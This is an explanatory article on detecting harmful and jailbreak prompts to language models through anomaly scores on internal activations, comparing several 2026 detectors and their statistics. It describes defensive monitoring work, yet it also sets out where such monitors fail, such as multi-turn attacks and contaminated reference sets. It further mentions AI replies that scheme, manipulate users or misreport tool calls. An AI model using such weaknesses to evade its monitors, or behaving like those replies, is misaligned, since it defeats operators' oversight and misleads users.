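# Detecting harmful prompts to language models by anomaly detection on internal activations

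## What the detector does and what it takes for granted

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, try to keep people from using them for purposes such as writing malware or planning attacks. One safeguard is to check each prompt before the model answers it. One way to do this is anomaly detection on internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. An engineer records the activations for a collection of harmless prompts (the reference set) and fits a statistical description to them. The detector then flags any later prompt whose activations match that description poorly. In the strict form of the method, the safe-only detector, the engineer uses no harmful examples at any stage.

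### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer uses the current vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 24 layers and vectors of 896 numbers, so a prompt of ten tokens yields 240 activations. Most detectors keep only a few of these, often from the last token, because only that token's vector can draw on the whole prompt.

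These numbers are useful because they carry information about a prompt's content. Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds, requests for a poison recipe and a soup recipe may have activations that point in measurably different directions, even if the requests share many words.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and users write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get around this training. A jailbreak might be a role-play in which the forbidden answer is part of the story, a string of odd characters that a computer search found to work, or a conversation that moves towards its goal in small steps. Because refusal training does not stop all jailbreaks, developers add separate classifiers. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, is a second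 language model that labels prompts or conversations safe or unsafe. A supervised probe is much smaller and classifies the activations of the model it protects. The simplest kind averages the activations of some harmful prompts, averages those of some harmless ones, and measures how far a new activation lies along the line from one average to the other. Probes began as a way to find out what information a model's activations contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and researchers later adapted them into safety monitors. Guard models and supervised probes both learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless.

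### One prompt through the detector

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives a simple example of a scoring rule built only from safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer ran 200 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca-Cleaned collection through a model and recorded the last-token activation at one layer. He then found the direction along which the activations vary most and measured the angle between each activation and that direction. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, another small Alibaba model, the angles of harmless prompts averaged about 1.17 radians, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The rule's only description of normal traffic is a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.

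When a new prompt arrives, the model processes it as usual and the detector copies out the activation at the chosen layer. The detector computes the angle θ and turns it into an anomaly score, which apart from a constant is

(θ − 1.17)² / (2 × 0.27²).

The score grows as the angle moves away from the harmless average in either direction. Harmful prompts in this model had a mean angle of about 1.80, roughly 2.3 standard deviations from the harmless average. The operator sets a score threshold in advance. The system lets through prompts that score below it and acts on those above it, for instance by refusing them, passing them to a slower and stricter check, or storing them for a person to review. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on a laptop graphics card, scoring added 0.43 milliseconds to the roughly 21 milliseconds the model took to process the prompt.

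The detector has to count deviations on both sides of the harmless average. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B models, harmful prompts had smaller angles than that average (about 1.34 radians against 1.82), so a rule that flagged only large angles would have missed them.

### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives five harmless prompts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and four harmful prompts the scores 5, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 4.5, it flags all four harmful prompts and one harmless one. Recall, the share of harmful prompts flagged, is 100%, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 lowers the false positive rate to zero but also lowers recall to 25%.

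AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. But the detector catches only one of the four harmful prompts if no false alarms are allowed, because the threshold must then be above 8, the score of one unusual harmless prompt. That prompt accounts for the other three pairs, so it lowers the AUROC only from 1 to 0.85.

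The same thing happens with real classifiers. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) ran several guard models on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had fairly close AUROCs, 0.994 and 0.939, but at a false positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful prompts and ShieldGemma caught 30%. An AUROC alone therefore shows that a score contains some information about harm, but not whether the score is good enough to deploy.

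### Why give up labels

Expense is a weak reason to avoid training on harmful prompts, because supervised probes can work well with few of them. Llorente-Saguer also fitted such probes with just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Across 12 small models, the best kind of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.982, with 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate. On harmful requests from two other collections, not used in fitting, the probes' AUROC was about 0.96. However, these were plainly worded English requests, and he did not test the probes on adversarial suffixes or on conversations that escalate over several turns.

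The better reason for modelling safe traffic is coverage. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, point out that unsafe inputs can change drastically once a system is in use, as people invent jailbreaks and kinds of harm appear that are missing from the labelled set. A description of safe traffic isn't built around particular categories of harm, so these changes can't make it out of date.

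Commercial guard models make it hard to measure how poorly training on labelled examples carries over to new kinds of harm, because their training data may already include whatever a tester thinks up. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. In several of the seven, the harm is in the model's reply rather than the user's prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard caught 90.8% of harmful examples of the kinds it had been trained on. Its recall on the seven unseen kinds averaged 31.3% (calculated here from the paper's separate figures). It caught 82.7% of replies that try to control the user, 46.3% of jailbreaks, and none of the replies containing insecure code.

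The natural response is to label more kinds of harm, which Feng and colleagues tried. They added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested on the one left out. The variety made little difference for most kinds, but for some, such as an assistant that hides its use of tools, it helped well beyond what any single added kind could explain.

Training without labels reduces the detector's performance. On Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.937 for their best detector trained only on safe prompts and 0.972 for a supervised probe. An engineer can build a detector without harmful examples but needs some to estimate its recall.

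### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

The method was used on image classifiers before it was used on chatbots. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to detect pictures unlike any the classifier had been trained on. Classifiers often give such pictures a confident but meaningless label. The paper modelled the activations of each known class as a Gaussian cloud and scored a new picture by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cloud, which is its distance from the cloud's centre in units of the spread in each direction. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the score rejected 90.9% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. The paper also applied the score to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the classifier.

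Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied the Mahalanobis score to text. Their systems sorted customers' requests into known intents (150 of them in one dataset) and had to reject everything else. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.984 on that dataset. The system wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's messages because it was close in meaning to a known intent, sending a text message.

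These results are old, and they come from small classifiers whose familiar data was already sorted into classes. Later work applied the idea to jailbreaks. JailDAM, a 2025 detector for models that accept images as well as text, learns what harmless inputs look like and treats inputs that differ from them as attacks. Llorente-Saguer's angle score applies the same principle to a language model's activations. A related line of research, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for cases where a model has produced its output through an unusual internal process.

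An image classifier should reject any unfamiliar picture, whatever it shows, so the goal there was to detect unfamiliarity itself. Jailbreak detection instead uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for harm.

### The inference underneath

The detector depends on harmful prompts producing unusual activations and harmless prompts producing usual ones. The best score for separating the two groups is the likelihood ratio p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless), which compares how common an activation x is among harmful prompts with how common it is among harmless ones. A safe-only detector estimates only the denominator. Ranking prompts by the denominator alone is sure to give the right order if the numerator is the same everywhere, as it would be if harmful prompts were scattered evenly over the whole space. But harmful prompts are not scattered evenly. In Llorente-Saguer's models, their angles bunched far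 more tightly than those of harmless prompts, and the detector worked because the bunch happened to lie where harmless prompts are rare.

The second assumption, in the denominator, is that future harmless traffic will resemble the reference set. Either assumption can fail without the other, so there are four cases.

| Prompt | Activation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Usual | A request for a soup recipe | Passes, correctly |
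| Harmful | Unusual | A request for malware inside an elaborate role-play | Flagged, correctly |
| Harmful | Usual | An attack spread over several innocent-looking messages | Passes: a missed attack |
| Harmless | Unusual | A friendly chat in Swahili, when the reference set is in English | Flagged: a false alarm |

On simple tests, nearly everything falls into the first two rows. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a Mahalanobis detector fitted to 414 harmless inputs of LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text. It distinguished three collections of attacks from other inputs in the same harmless dataset with an AUROC of 0.994. Llorente-Saguer's angle score had AUROCs between 0.937 and 0.964 on six small language models, but he chose the layer using results on harmful prompts, so the detector was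 not strictly safe-only.

Such figures warrant some caution, because a test of this kind compares one dataset with another, and datasets differ in more than harm. In his follow-up on supervised probes, Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, while most of the Alpaca instructions do not. Punctuation alone separated the two with an AUROC above 0.99. His earlier experiment had compared the same two collections. Once he stripped the punctuation and added other datasets, a related angle score fitted only to harmless prompts stayed below an AUROC of 0.78, with recall under 5% at a 1% false positive rate. He also changed other things, including which token positions he used, so the full stops may explain only part of the drop.

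False alarms increase when the harmless test data become more varied. When *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* added harmless inputs of kinds JailDAM had not been fitted to, such as questions about medical scans, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It still caught about 95% of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were genuine fell from 95% to 57%. JailDAM works on the output of a separate image-and-text encoder, so the result does not transfer directly to activations, but Feng and colleagues got worse results with activations. When they translated harmless conversations into Swahili, their guard model flagged none of them on its own and 98.4% with a Mahalanobis score added.

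The rate of missed attacks is harder to measure because it depends on what attackers think of. The same LLaVA study tried attacks built up over several turns from requests that seem benign. Two detectors trained on other kinds of attack failed to detect them until they received a few examples. Neither detector was safe-only, but a safe-only detector faces the same difficulty because the messages resemble ordinary ones. Feng and colleagues found something similar in replies that flatter or try to control the user. The activations for these replies lay close to those of conversations the guard had been trained on, and the Mahalanobis score added comparatively little.

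An engineer can fix false alarms on Swahili prompts by adding Swahili to the reference set. No such fix exists for a harmful prompt whose activation lies in the middle of the harmless ones, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much of the ordinary traffic.

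## Choosing the reference set and the activations to record

An engineer has to decide which harmless traffic to sample and which model, layers and token to read activations from. These choices determine what the detector will treat as normal. Llorente-Saguer, Chen and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues made very different choices, as did Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, whose detector follows how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

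| Detector | Reference data | Model read | Layer | Text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | 200 harmless prompts | Deployed model | The one with the best AUROC | Prompt, last token |
| Zhang and colleagues | 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts | Deployed model | All | Prompt, last token |
| Chen and colleagues | About 206,000 harmless examples | Deployed model | One, past the middle | Response, last token |
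| Feng and colleagues | Harmless conversations from the guard's training data | Guard model | Final | Prompt and response |

### Which harmless traffic, and how much

Ideally the reference set would be a sample of the traffic the product will receive. All four papers used public collections instead. Llorente-Saguer took every reference prompt from Alpaca-Cleaned. Chen and colleagues pooled nine general collections, covering mathematics, programming, exam questions and everyday instructions. They also added the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, two datasets that supplied their harmful test examples as well. This prevents the detector from succeeding merely because the harmful examples come from an unfamiliar dataset. But choosing the added examples this way requires knowing where the harmful ones will come from, which an operator facing new attacks does not know.

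Zhang and colleagues made a quarter of their harmless set what they call pseudo-malicious prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. Detectors easily mistake these for harmful prompts. The prompts came from OR-Bench, which they also used to test for these false alarms, so the test may underestimate the detector's false alarm rate.

A company's own logs would match its traffic better than any public collection, but they contain attacks that someone has to find and remove.

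The number of examples needed depends on how much the detector has to estimate. Llorente-Saguer's angle score needs only one direction, a mean and a standard deviation. With about 100 reference prompts, its AUROC passed 0.90 at nearly every layer, and with only 10 to 20, it was typically above 0.85 in the late layers. Beyond about 30 prompts, the order in which he added them made almost no difference. All these prompts came from one collection of short instructions, so the results show how quickly the estimate stabilizes for one kind of traffic, whereas a chatbot's users send many kinds.

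A full Gaussian description needs far more data. Each activation vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the description requires estimating 4,096 averages and about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated spread is zero in some directions. The Mahalanobis distance divides by that spread, so it is undefined without a correction.

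Chen and colleagues' detector sorts harmless activations into 50 to 200 clusters and compares each new activation with the nearest one. For a detector of this kind, the rarest sort of harmless traffic decides how much data is enough. The paper proves a bound on how often the fitted detector disagrees, on harmless inputs, with the one that unlimited harmless data would produce. One condition of the proof is

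nπ ≥ 8 ln(4K/δ),

where n is the size of the reference set, π the share of traffic in the smallest cluster, K the number of clusters and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 clusters and δ at 5%, the smallest cluster needs an expected 72 examples. If that cluster accounts for one input in 10,000, the reference set needs about 720,000. The bound concerns harmless inputs only, and more harmless data will not help if harmful inputs fall in the same place.

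Larger sets also take longer to record. Llorente-Saguer's 200 prompts took under three seconds on a laptop, whereas Chen and colleagues had each model write a reply to every input. Storage is a minor concern by comparison. At two bytes per number, storing one activation from one layer of Llama 3 8B for each of 206,000 examples takes about 1.7 gigabytes, and storing one from each of its 32 layers takes about 54 gigabytes.

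### Which model to read

The deployed model already computes its activations, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. But the detector works only for that model. For each of their six models, Chen and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The score threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples was 18.9 in one model and 2,094 in another. A company that replaces its model has to record the reference set's activations again and repeat every later step.

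The deployed model may also be too small for this kind of detection to work well. On Qwen2-1.5B, every detector that Chen and colleagues fitted without harmful examples had an AUROC below 0.80. On each of the five larger models, which had 8 to 26 billion parameters, the best of these detectors exceeded 0.90. They conclude that the quality of a model's activations limits how well any scoring rule can perform.

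Safety training seems to matter less. Llorente-Saguer tested three versions of each of his two model families: the base model before any instruction training, the chat model, and an "abliterated" model, edited to remove the direction in activation space that produces refusals. Base models had an AUROC about 0.015 higher than chat models, and abliterated models came within 0.005 of chat models. He concludes that a model represents harmful intent separately from the mechanism that refuses it. That may be right, but full stops also distinguish his harmful prompts from his harmless ones, and removing refusals would not remove that difference. The same experiment on datasets matched for punctuation would be more convincing.

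The main alternative to recording the deployed model's activations is to record those of a guard model. Both models then have to process every conversation, which raises computing costs. But the operator can keep the detector when the deployed model changes, or use it with a model whose activations aren't accessible. Feng and colleagues found that the activations of their trained guard model worked better than those of a pretrained model.

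However, Feng and colleagues suggest that training a guard can erase distinctions that don't matter for its training data. When they plotted the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard along their main directions of variation, familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. If a new kind of harm differs from ordinary conversation only in one of the erased distinctions, its activations will look familiar. The guard also learned from harmful examples, so a detector that uses its activations is not safe-only, even though the Gaussian is fitted only to harmless conversations.

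### Which layer

Chen and colleagues chose a layer past the middle of each model. They argue that features relevant to safety have formed by that point, but the activation has not yet become specialized for predicting the next word. This reasoning applies less to a guard model, because its final layer is used to judge safety rather than to choose the next word.

To check their rule, they repeated the experiment at six to eight layers in each of three models, using jailbreaks as the harmful examples. In Llama 3 8B, their chosen layer, 25, had the best AUROC of those tried, 0.956, while layer 24 had 0.799. They had tuned the detector's other settings at layer 25 and kept them fixed for the comparison, so some of the drop may come from settings that didn't suit the other layers. The chosen layer was also the best in GPT-oss 20B. In Gemma 4 26B, the chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.828, and switching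 to layer 12 would have raised it by 0.135 to 0.963, although the paper describes the gain from searching for a better layer as small.

An engineer needs harmful examples to find out which layer is better. Llorente-Saguer reports choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on his harmful test prompts, which was layer 20 of 24 in five of his models and layer 10 in the sixth. The best and worst layers in each model differed by less than 0.08, so choosing a layer without harmful examples would have lowered the AUROC by less than 0.08. The jumps in Llama 3 and Gemma suggest that the choice of layer matters more for larger models and harder attacks.

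Zhang and colleagues argue against relying on any single layer, because the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts to the same model. They measured whether jailbreaks lay closer to harmless prompts or to plainly harmful ones at each layer. In one family of attacks, the jailbreaks most resembled harmful requests in layers 16 to 20, then moved closer to the harmless prompts after about layer 22. A detector using only a late layer would therefore test these jailbreaks where they look most like harmless prompts. Recording every layer avoids this problem but requires comparing each prompt with the 1,600 reference prompts once per layer.

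### Prompt or response, and which token

A detector that uses activations from the last token of the prompt can block a request before the model writes anything, but it is sensitive to how the prompt ends. The angles for Llorente-Saguer's harmful prompts varied about a tenth as much as those for his harmless ones. He thinks this is most likely because AdvBench prompts share a sentence template, which would make their last-token activations nearly identical and mean that the detector partly measures the template.

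Using more tokens reduces the dependence on the last one. HSF, an earlier detector that Zhang and colleagues tested, joins the activations of the last few tokens into one long vector and passes it to a small classifier. Fitting a Gaussian to longer vectors requires estimating more covariances. Averaging activations over tokens keeps the vector short but can hide a signal that appears in only a few tokens. Feng and colleagues saw the same problem with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely each token is under a language model. Averaged over a conversation, it detected flattering replies, in which many tokens were unusual, but not lies about failed tool calls, in which only a few were.

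Some harms appear only in the response. In three of the seven kinds of failure that Feng and colleagues tested (scheming, extreme sycophancy and attempts to control the user), the prompts came from the same source as the harmless training prompts and only the final replies differed, so a detector that reads only the prompt can't catch them. Reading the response also shows whether an attack worked. Chen and colleagues count an attack that the model correctly refused as safe, and they include such refusals in their reference set alongside ordinary answers.

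A detector that reads the last response token cannot block a prompt before the model generates a reply. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model, and that computation is wasted if the system then discards the reply. If the operator holds each reply back until the check is done, users no longer see text appear as the model writes it. If the system shows the reply at once, the alarm comes after the user has read it. A model that can send emails or run code may already have done so by the time the check is done.

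Published figures for the two kinds of detector are hard to compare because they describe different tasks. In Llorente-Saguer's test, a detector must identify harmful requests, regardless of how the model would have answered. A detector that reads responses can correctly leave a harmful request unflagged if the model refused it.

### Harmful prompts in the reference set

If harmful prompts slip into the reference set, the detector learns to treat them as normal. With a Gaussian fit, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that harmful prompts make up a share ε of the set and that all of them lie D standard deviations from the harmless average in the same direction. They pull the average towards themselves and inflate the measured spread, so their squared distance shrinks from D² to

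(1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²).

Harmful prompts in the reference set make similar prompts look less anomalous, an effect statisticians call masking. Harmful prompts that lie 10 standard deviations from the mean of the harmless ones appear only 7.0 away if they make up 1% of the set, 4.0 at 5% and 2.9 at 10%. If they make up a fraction ε of the set, their apparent distance cannot exceed √((1 − ε)/ε), however far away they start. This limit is 3 when ε is 10%. Masking mainly hides the kinds of harm that are in the set, so harmful prompts that lie in other directions still stand out.

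Harmful prompts in the reference set affect other scoring rules differently. If a detector measures the distance to the single nearest reference prompt, one harmful prompt in the set is enough to make close copies of it look normal. Zhang and colleagues average over the ten nearest harmless prompts, which reduces the effect of a single harmful prompt included by mistake. If a detector uses clusters, the damage is likely to be concentrated in a few of them. In Chen and colleagues' models, between two and nine clusters held half of all the harmful test examples, so harmful examples in the reference set would probably gather in the same clusters and shift the cluster centres towards harmful prompts.

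To reduce false alarms, Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for their Gaussian fit. The detector then flagged 7.6% of Swahili conversations instead of nearly all of them. Including 20 harmful conversations of one kind might make that kind of harm look normal just as easily.

Cleaning the reference set is difficult because a search needs a specific target. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of their training data for the seven failures they meant to keep out. It usually reported matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. This check was possible because they knew which failures to look for. An operator cleaning logs can remove known kinds of harm, but attacks that nobody has recognised yet will stay in, and the detector is meant to catch those. If the operator uses a guard model to clean the logs, the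 reference set also depends indirectly on the labelled harmful examples used to train the guard.

The choice of token affects which examples contaminate the reference set. Chen and colleagues' reference set includes refusals of jailbreak attempts. Including them is reasonable at the last response token, because the activation there can reflect the refusal. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet written its refusal, so the same examples would add activations of attacks to the reference set, labelled as harmless.

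### Who really uses no labelled attacks

Harmful examples can enter at several stages of developing a detector, although papers often describe their detectors as needing no labelled attacks or no harmful data. The table sorts detectors by the most extensive use each makes of harmful examples.

| Grade | Use of harmful data | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None at any stage | None of the detectors compared here |
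| 2 | To pick the layer or other settings | Llorente-Saguer's angle score; Chen and colleagues' cluster detector |
| 3 | Plain harmful requests, but no jailbreaks | Zhang and colleagues' neighbour-rank detector |
| 4 | A small harmful sample, for calibration | Chen and colleagues' calibrated version |
| 5 | Both classes modelled | Feng and colleagues' guard with a Mahalanobis score; HSF; supervised probes |

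Chen and colleagues write that they use "no unsafe labels at any point". They chose their layers without consulting the results, but they say they selected each detector's settings by AUROC, which can't be calculated without harmful examples. These settings, such as the number of sparse-autoencoder features used in the score, make a large difference. In Qwen3 8B, with 100 clusters, a score based on 50 features had an AUROC of 0.378, worse than guessing, and one based on 200 features had 0.915. An engineer with only harmless data could not have told which was better. The reference set also contains refused attacks, so someone had to collect jailbreaks and identify the ones that failed.

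The calibrated version adjusts the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of some unfamiliar harmless data. The harmful pool contains about 314,000 examples, so 1% is about 3,100. In his follow-up paper on supervised probes, Llorente-Saguer needed only 100 harmful prompts for training. Chen and colleagues also tried much smaller samples, and calibration still improved the scores with about ten examples of each kind.

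Zhang and colleagues' detector needs plain harmful requests in its reference set. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. If the set contained only harmless prompts, the nearest would always rank first, and the ranks would carry no information. The anomaly detector that judges these ranks is fitted only to harmless prompts, and no jailbreaks are used. However, some of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, and the test jailbreaks are disguised AdvBench requests, so the reference set may include undisguised versions of the test requests.

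Feng and colleagues' guard is in the last grade because it learned from labelled examples of both classes. They also used harmful conversations to set the weight of the Mahalanobis score. But they didn't use any of the seven test failures, which include jailbreaks, to train the guard or set the weight. Their test is therefore better evidence of how a detector handles new attacks than a test of a grade 2 detector on the same attacks used to choose its settings.

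A detector trained without jailbreaks may still have been trained on other harmful data. Zhang and colleagues list nine earlier detectors that use a model's internal features, and by their count six needed jailbreaks for training. The other three did not, but that does not rule out training on plain harmful requests.

A developer who has some harmful examples can use them to choose the layer without spoiling the evaluation. Llorente-Saguer recommends choosing it on a separate set of prompts and reporting results on the rest. To estimate performance against new attacks, the two sets should also contain different kinds of attack, because otherwise the chosen layer may suit only the kinds the developer already had.

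## Scoring a prompt by its distance from a Gaussian fit

A standard way to compute an anomaly score is to fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the activations recorded on harmless prompts. Each new activation's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's centre.

### From density to distance

A Gaussian in d dimensions has two parameters. The mean μ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its density at an activation x is

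p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

−log p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + a constant.

The expression (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, D². Because the constant is the same for every prompt, a prompt with a larger D always has a lower fitted density.

The formula is easier to read along the principal directions of the data, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated. If the harmless activations have variance vᵢ along direction i, and the new activation lies zᵢ from the mean along it, then

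D² = z₁²/v₁ + z₂²/v₂ + … + z_d²/v_d.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with mean (0, 0) and variances 100 and 1, so the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which gives D = 1, and (0, 5) is five away, which gives D = 5. The first point is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but the density at the second is about 163,000 times lower because harmless activations rarely lie that far from the mean in the second direction. In two dimensions, 1% of harmless points have a D above 3.03, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would pass (10, 0) and flag (0, 5).

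The score is reliable only if the harmless activations form a single elliptical cluster, the reference set is large enough to estimate the covariance, and the activations from later harmless prompts follow the same distribution.

### One cluster, shaped like an ellipse

A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean and falls in every direction, so it can fit badly when harmless prompts form separate clusters. Suppose the harmless prompts are programming questions and small talk, which form equal-sized clusters centred at −10 and +10 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. A prompt at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, even though there are no harmless prompts near it. A prompt at 15 is five standard deviations from the centre of the nearest cluster, but its Mahalanobis distance from the fitted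 Gaussian is only about 1.5.

Clusters can also differ in how widely they spread. In Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues examined the 98 clusters that contained at least ten harmless examples. A single threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples overall flagged none of the harmless examples in 71 clusters and more than half in seven others. They scored examples by distance to the nearest cluster centre rather than by Mahalanobis distance, but a single Gaussian has the same weakness because it applies one covariance matrix to all traffic.

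A Gaussian can fit poorly even when the activations form a single cluster. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions, and any one concept is absent from most prompts. For example, a concept might have strength 0 in 99% of harmless prompts and strength 10 in the rest. Its mean is then 0.1 and its standard deviation almost exactly 1, so the harmless prompts that contain the concept lie about 10 standard deviations from the mean. A prompt with strength 5 lies only about 4.9 standard deviations away, so it gets a lower anomaly score than those prompts even though no harmless prompt has that strength.

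The activations do not have to be exactly Gaussian for the ranking of prompts to hold, because any distribution with ellipsoidal contours and a density that falls outwards gives the same order. The Gaussian shape of the tails matters when an engineer calculates the false positive rate from theory instead of measuring it.

### Estimating 8.4 million numbers

When a model's activations have 4,096 numbers, Σ has 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from a small reference set. With 200 prompts, the estimated covariance matrix has rank at most 199, because estimating the mean uses up one degree of freedom. The estimate has zero variance in the other 3,897 directions, so it cannot be inverted to give Σ⁻¹.

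Dropping those directions makes the formula computable. But in the 199 directions that remain, every reference prompt has the same squared distance, 199²/200, or about 198, so the distance can't be used to distinguish a typical harmless prompt from an odd one.

Once there are more prompts than dimensions, the inverse normally exists, but it is biased. The smallest variances tend to be underestimated, and the score divides by them. For Gaussian data, this multiplies the average D² of new harmless prompts by roughly n/(n − d), where n is the number of reference prompts. With 8,192 reference prompts, twice the number of dimensions, the average is about 8,200 instead of 4,096. With the roughly 165,000 that Chen and colleagues used for fitting, it is about 4,200. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each of 100 clusters would leave an average of 1,650 prompts per cluster, again fewer than the number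 of dimensions.

Shrinkage is one remedy. The engineer replaces the estimated covariance S with

(1 − α)S + ατI,

where τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. This raises the small variances and lowers the large ones, so every direction has some spread and the inverse exists even with 200 prompts. The cost is a weaker response in directions where harmless activations hardly vary. In the two-dimensional example, an α of 0.1 changes the variances from 100 and 1 to about 95 and 6. The distance of (0, 5) drops from 5 to about 2, while that of (10, 0) stays close to 1.

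Chen and colleagues used a simpler version in the Mahalanobis detector they compared with their own. They added a constant λ to every variance and tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.1, of which the smallest gave the best AUROC in all six models. This result is weak evidence about small reference sets, because theirs was already large enough for the covariance matrix to be inverted. An engineer without harmful examples can instead pick the α that gives the highest density to harmless prompts kept out of the fit, though the α that best describes harmless traffic may not give the best detector.

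Another remedy is a diagonal covariance matrix, which keeps the 4,096 variances and sets all the covariances to zero. A modest reference set is enough to estimate the variances, but the fit then ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Under the full covariance matrix, the point (2, 2) is at distance 2.1 from the mean, while (2, −2), which goes against the correlation, is at distance 8.9. Under the diagonal matrix, both points are at distance 2.8.

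Ignoring correlations may do less damage if the coordinates are features from a sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate an activation into concepts. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a diagonal fit on such features. They trained models to answer questions correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when other names did. They then looked for the faulty answers with detectors fitted only to correct ones. A full covariance matrix for 16,384 features, the dictionary size that Chen and colleagues used, would have about 134 million distinct variances and covariances. A diagonal fit avoids the covariances but still needs a correction for any feature that never appears in the reference set, because its variance is zero. Johnston and colleagues also tried a separate score that counts such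 features.

The engineer can also project each activation onto fewer dimensions before fitting the Gaussian. Johnston and colleagues tested a version that kept only the top principal components, the directions in which the reference activations vary most. The variances along these directions are the easiest to estimate, but an attack may stand out in a direction that was dropped. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the first direction would place (0, 5) at the mean.

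Choosing directions for their relevance to harm avoids this, but requires harmful examples. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reduces each prompt to 15 numbers, which measure how closely its activations at several layers and token positions align with a refusal direction. A Gaussian in 15 dimensions has 15 means and 120 distinct variances and covariances, which a few hundred prompts can estimate. However, finding the refusal direction required plainly harmful prompts, so the detector is not safe-only.

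### How dimension dilutes a signal

A full Gaussian fit has another weakness that no amount of reference data removes. Suppose the harmless activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the engineer knows μ and Σ exactly. For a harmless prompt, D² is then the sum of 4,096 independent squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean 4,096, variance 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90.5.

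A typical harmless prompt therefore lies about √4,096 = 64 from the mean, and almost none lie close to the mean. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100, about what we would expect from models with a few thousand dimensions.

For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold on D² has to be about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, at 4,096 + 2.33 × 90.5 ≈ 4,307. If harmful prompts have the same distribution as harmless ones, except for a shift of δ standard deviations along one direction, the shift adds δ² to their average D². Half of the harmful prompts exceed the threshold when δ² is about 211, or δ is about 14.5.

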